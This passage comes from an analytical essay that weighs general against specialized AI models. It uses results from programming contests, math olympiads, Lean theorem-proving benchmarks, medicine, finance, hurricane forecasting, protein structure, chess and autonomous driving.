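Tuning more than doubled the small model's scores and brought it about level with a general model that uses 18 times as many active parameters. If their answers are about equally long, the tuned model does the same work for a small fraction of the cost. This is the strongest evidence here that a specialist can survive by being cheaper. The tuned model is a specialist only in a narrow sense, though, since it started as a general model and learned from another general model's solutions.

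The small model also shows how much a general model's progress limits the specialized models trained on its output. DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated the 1.2 million worked solutions used to train Nano-CC, and it still beat Nano-CC on two of the three tests. GLM-5.2, with no tuning by NVIDIA, beat every NVIDIA-tuned model in the table. After the team trained Ultra on GLM-5.2's solutions, Ultra scored 59.4% on IOI 2025, compared with 66.0% for GLM-5.2.

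NVIDIA's systems made up much of the difference by making many attempts. In each of five rounds, they wrote up to 200 programs per problem, submitted ten varied ones and used the scores to guide the next round. This raised Nano-CC's score on IOI 2025 from 291 to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. But general models could benefit from such a procedure too. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that gpt-oss-120b, a general model, reached gold on those problems with a contest-specific method for generating, grouping and choosing programs.

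### From AlphaProof to Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was a much more independent specialist. Its 3-billion-parameter network wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network was trained first on mathematical text and computer code, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. After that it learned by trial and error, trying to prove or disprove statements from a collection of about 80 million. This last phase took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's TPU chips running for 20 days.

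Even AlphaProof relied on a general model. People had written far too few problems in Lean, so the team tuned a version of Gemini, Google's general model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often translating the same problem several ways.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2, a system specialized for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days.

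A year later, a version of Gemini called Deep Think scored 35, enough for gold. It read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the contest's limit of 4.5 hours per session. The problems differed from the previous year's, so the seven-point gain doesn't measure the improvement exactly, but working without translators or extra days was clearly an advance.

This Gemini was a general model, but it differed slightly from the one customers used because Google had specially prepared it for mathematics. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that Google trained it further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about IMO problems.

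OpenAI also scored 35 in 2025 with an experimental model. Its researcher Alexander Wei, in a post quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, said the company reached that score "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through general training methods and more computation while answering. The methods may well have been general, but the project had a narrower aim. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, a few months before the contest three people at OpenAI set out to use olympiad problems to train a model that could work on proofs for hours. As with Sutton's chess example, a general method can produce a system prepared for one kind of task.

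These models' performance on other tasks was better evidence that they were general. Two months after the IMO, an advanced version of the same Gemini model reached gold-medal level at the ICPC World Finals by solving 10 of the 12 programming problems (Lin and Cheng, 2025, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). AlphaProof could not have entered because it could only produce proofs in Lean.

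### Full marks in 2026

By July 2026 several general models could solve the whole IMO paper. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scored 42 out of 42 with dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in its family. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, a start-up that specializes in mathematics, and all four scored 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

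The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) used stricter grading, giving no credit for a proof with any important gap. Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5, running in the company's own coding agent, still solved all six IMO problems. A specialized system could at best have tied with it, so the IMO can no longer show whether specialized systems are ahead.

Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) can show what specialized and general models cost. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines two copies of Nemotron-3-Ultra, tuned to write and check proofs, with the untuned original. The system entered officially and scored 30, one point above the gold threshold. It took 1,464 GPU-hours to find the six proofs it submitted. The software company Cline ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, on the same problems, and reports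 in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* that it also scored 30.

Even at a dollar per GPU-hour, NVIDIA's search would have cost about 12,000 times as much. The scores are not fully comparable, because official IMO graders marked NVIDIA's proofs, while Cline, which sells a coding tool, arranged its own blind grading. NVIDIA also wanted to study and publish a method, not to find the cheapest one. But the difference is so large that the general model would still be cheaper in mathematics even if the estimate were far off. In programming, the small Nemotron was the cheaper option.

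### Research mathematics

Specialists do better on harder problems. Lean-Eval is a set of research-level theorems to prove in Lean, and Zhang and colleagues list these results.

| System | Kind | Solved, out of 304 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Zhang and colleagues' workflow | General model, added software | 251 |
| AxiomProver | Mathematics specialist | 246 |
| Tau | Mathematics specialist | 200 |
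| Aristotle | Mathematics specialist | 162 |
| Seed-Prover | Mathematics specialist | 156 |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI's own result | General model | 112 |

GPT-5.6, a general model, finished just ahead of AxiomProver with the added workflow but came last without it, with fewer than half as many proofs as AxiomProver. The workflow gives the model a separate reviewer, a program that checks each proof, and a library of results it has already proved. On 100 of the problems, GPT-5.6 in an ordinary coding agent solved 34 in about 30 hours and then no more. With the workflow, it kept finding proofs for 150 hours and solved 63.

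A lead of five problems is weak evidence that one approach is better, because nobody controlled for computing power. Axiom has published proofs from an earlier contest but no full description of its system, so outsiders can't compare its costs or judge how much it relies on a general model. Some products sold as provers do rely on a general model. For example, the company Logical Intelligence reports solving 668 of 672 university contest problems with its Aleph Prover, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

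Much of what a general model needs to solve mathematics problems may not be specific to mathematics. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3 of 50 university contest problems in Lean when it had to answer directly. It solved 46 in the ordinary coding agent, where it could run programs and correct its mistakes, and all 50 with the full workflow. These counts are provisional, but the increase from 3 to 46 came from general-purpose programming tools.

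AI also solved open research problems in 2026, but it is hard to tell how general the systems were. Google DeepMind's Aletheia answered four open questions from a database of conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It runs on a general model, Gemini Deep Think, but has separate parts for proposing, checking and revising proofs, which makes it a specialized system. OpenAI resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof in Lean. Zhang and colleagues point out that neither company has released both its model and the complete software around it. Mathematicians can check the proof, but that doesn't show how much special training or computing power was used to produce it.

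### Finance and medicine

Most early comparisons of general and specialized language models were in finance and medicine. In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, from scratch on text that was just over half financial documents. Later that year, researchers from Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on some of the same tests. GPT-4 got about 76% of multi-step questions about the figures in company reports right, while Bloomberg had reported 43% for its own model. BloombergGPT was an independent specialist, and it was almost certainly trained with far less computing power than GPT-4.

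Google's Med-PaLM 2, also from 2023, was a general model tuned for medicine that correctly answered 86.5% of a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. That November, Microsoft researchers reached 90.2% with GPT-4, without any medical tuning, by showing it similar questions with worked answers and combining several of its responses to each new question. This method used more computation per question, but a hospital or software company could use it without training a model.

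Good exam results don't establish which model is more useful on a ward. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there was still no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently beat general ones in everyday practice.

A fairer comparison uses models of the same size. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares UltraMedical, a medically tuned version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with its general counterpart. The medical model did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. The researchers found that tuning had changed how the model used what it already knew, making it rely too heavily on a few internal components that respond to jargon. Tuning can therefore do harm even when the general model is no larger. But both models are small by current standards, and understanding jargon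 is only part of medical work.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) covers more models with less control over their differences. On a test of scientific reasoning with images and text, four science-specialized models averaged 25.0% and 24 general ones averaged 37.3%. The models differed in size and training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of specialization, but a laboratory choosing among them would, on average, have gotten a higher score from a general model. It would still have needed to compare individual products, because one specialized model scored 29.0%, beating several middling general ones.

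The effect of tuning therefore depends on what the original model lacked. NVIDIA's small model was poor at contest programming, and tuning improved it enormously. Llama could already use a good deal of medical vocabulary, and tuning made it worse at doing so.

### Hurricanes

Specialized AI has a clear lead in hurricane forecasting. Google DeepMind's weather model is separate from Gemini and was trained on weather data. The company's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning, and announces its release for others to use.

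*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. By early September 2026, DeepMind's model had predicted that season's storm tracks more accurately than any other publicly available model, in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It had also been more accurate than the center's official track forecasts.

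In October, conventional models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast a track towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One correct forecast could be luck, so Franklin's figures for the season are better evidence.

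These comparisons are between weather models. Most older models calculate the physics of the atmosphere, while DeepMind's finds patterns in past weather. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) discusses analyses by the weather company HurriLab, which found that AI weather models were not all equally good. DeepMind's model therefore beat other specialized models, but the comparisons don't show how well a general model would do if someone trained it on the same weather data.

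Google is unusual in developing both a leading general model and this specialized one. Like Anton, the weather model has a rich owner, so larger developers' greater funding does not put it at a disadvantage.

### Proteins, chess and driving

AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned from shapes that laboratories had measured, and its main challengers, such as RoseTTAFold and Boltz, are also specialized protein models. A general model can describe a protein in words, but a chemist needs the position of each atom. To provide those positions, a general model would, in practice, run AlphaFold or one of its rivals.

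In chess, specialized programs such as Stockfish have been far stronger than any human for many years and run on an ordinary laptop. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for general models held by Google's Kaggle website in August 2025. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, roughly that of a casual player. General models have improved a great deal since then, but they would also have to match a program that examines millions of positions a second at almost no cost. For most purposes, it makes more sense for a general model to consult a chess program than to try to match it.

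In driving, general models challenge specialized ones more directly. In October 2024 the robotaxi company Waymo described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Gemini. It did well on public tests of planning a car's path. But it could handle only a few camera images at a time, did not use the laser and radar sensors that Waymo's cars carry, and needed a lot of computation. A car has to react within a fraction of a second using its onboard computer, so even an accurate model is no use if it is too slow. EMMA was a specialized model made by tuning a general one, so if this approach succeeds, it will show that tuning a general model works for driving.

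### What the remaining fields have in common

The hardware precedent suggested that general models would overtake specialized ones first in fields where answers are easy to check. That fits programming and mathematics, but it can't explain why specialized models still lead in chess and hurricane forecasting. A chess game has a definite result, and anyone can compare a hurricane forecast with the storm a few days later.

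The form of the data explains more about where general models have overtaken specialized ones. Olympiad problems and their solutions are text, and general models have already been trained on enormous amounts of similar material. Medical exams and financial reports are also mostly text. Weather models work with measurements of wind, temperature and pressure across the globe, protein models produce atomic positions, and a self-driving car receives a constant stream of sensor readings. Text about these subjects leaves out most of what a model would need to learn. Chess is an exception, since many games are available as text. Specialized chess programs have the advantage because their search is extremely fast and takes little computation.

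Specialized models may also lead in these fields because developers have put less effort into training general models for them. OpenAI and Google prepared models for olympiads, but no one has made a comparable effort to teach a general model to forecast hurricanes. If Gemini can look up the forecast from a separate weather model, Google gains little by teaching it to make its own. The specialized models' lead may therefore last a long time and still be weak evidence of what general models could learn to do.

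Where general models won, they did so partly because their developers added the specialists' training and tools. Google trained Gemini on theorem-proving before the 2025 olympiad, and GPT-5.6 needed a proof checker and a library of earlier results to surpass AxiomProver. Programming and mathematics also suited this approach because the same training improved a product that developers could sell to customers in many other fields.
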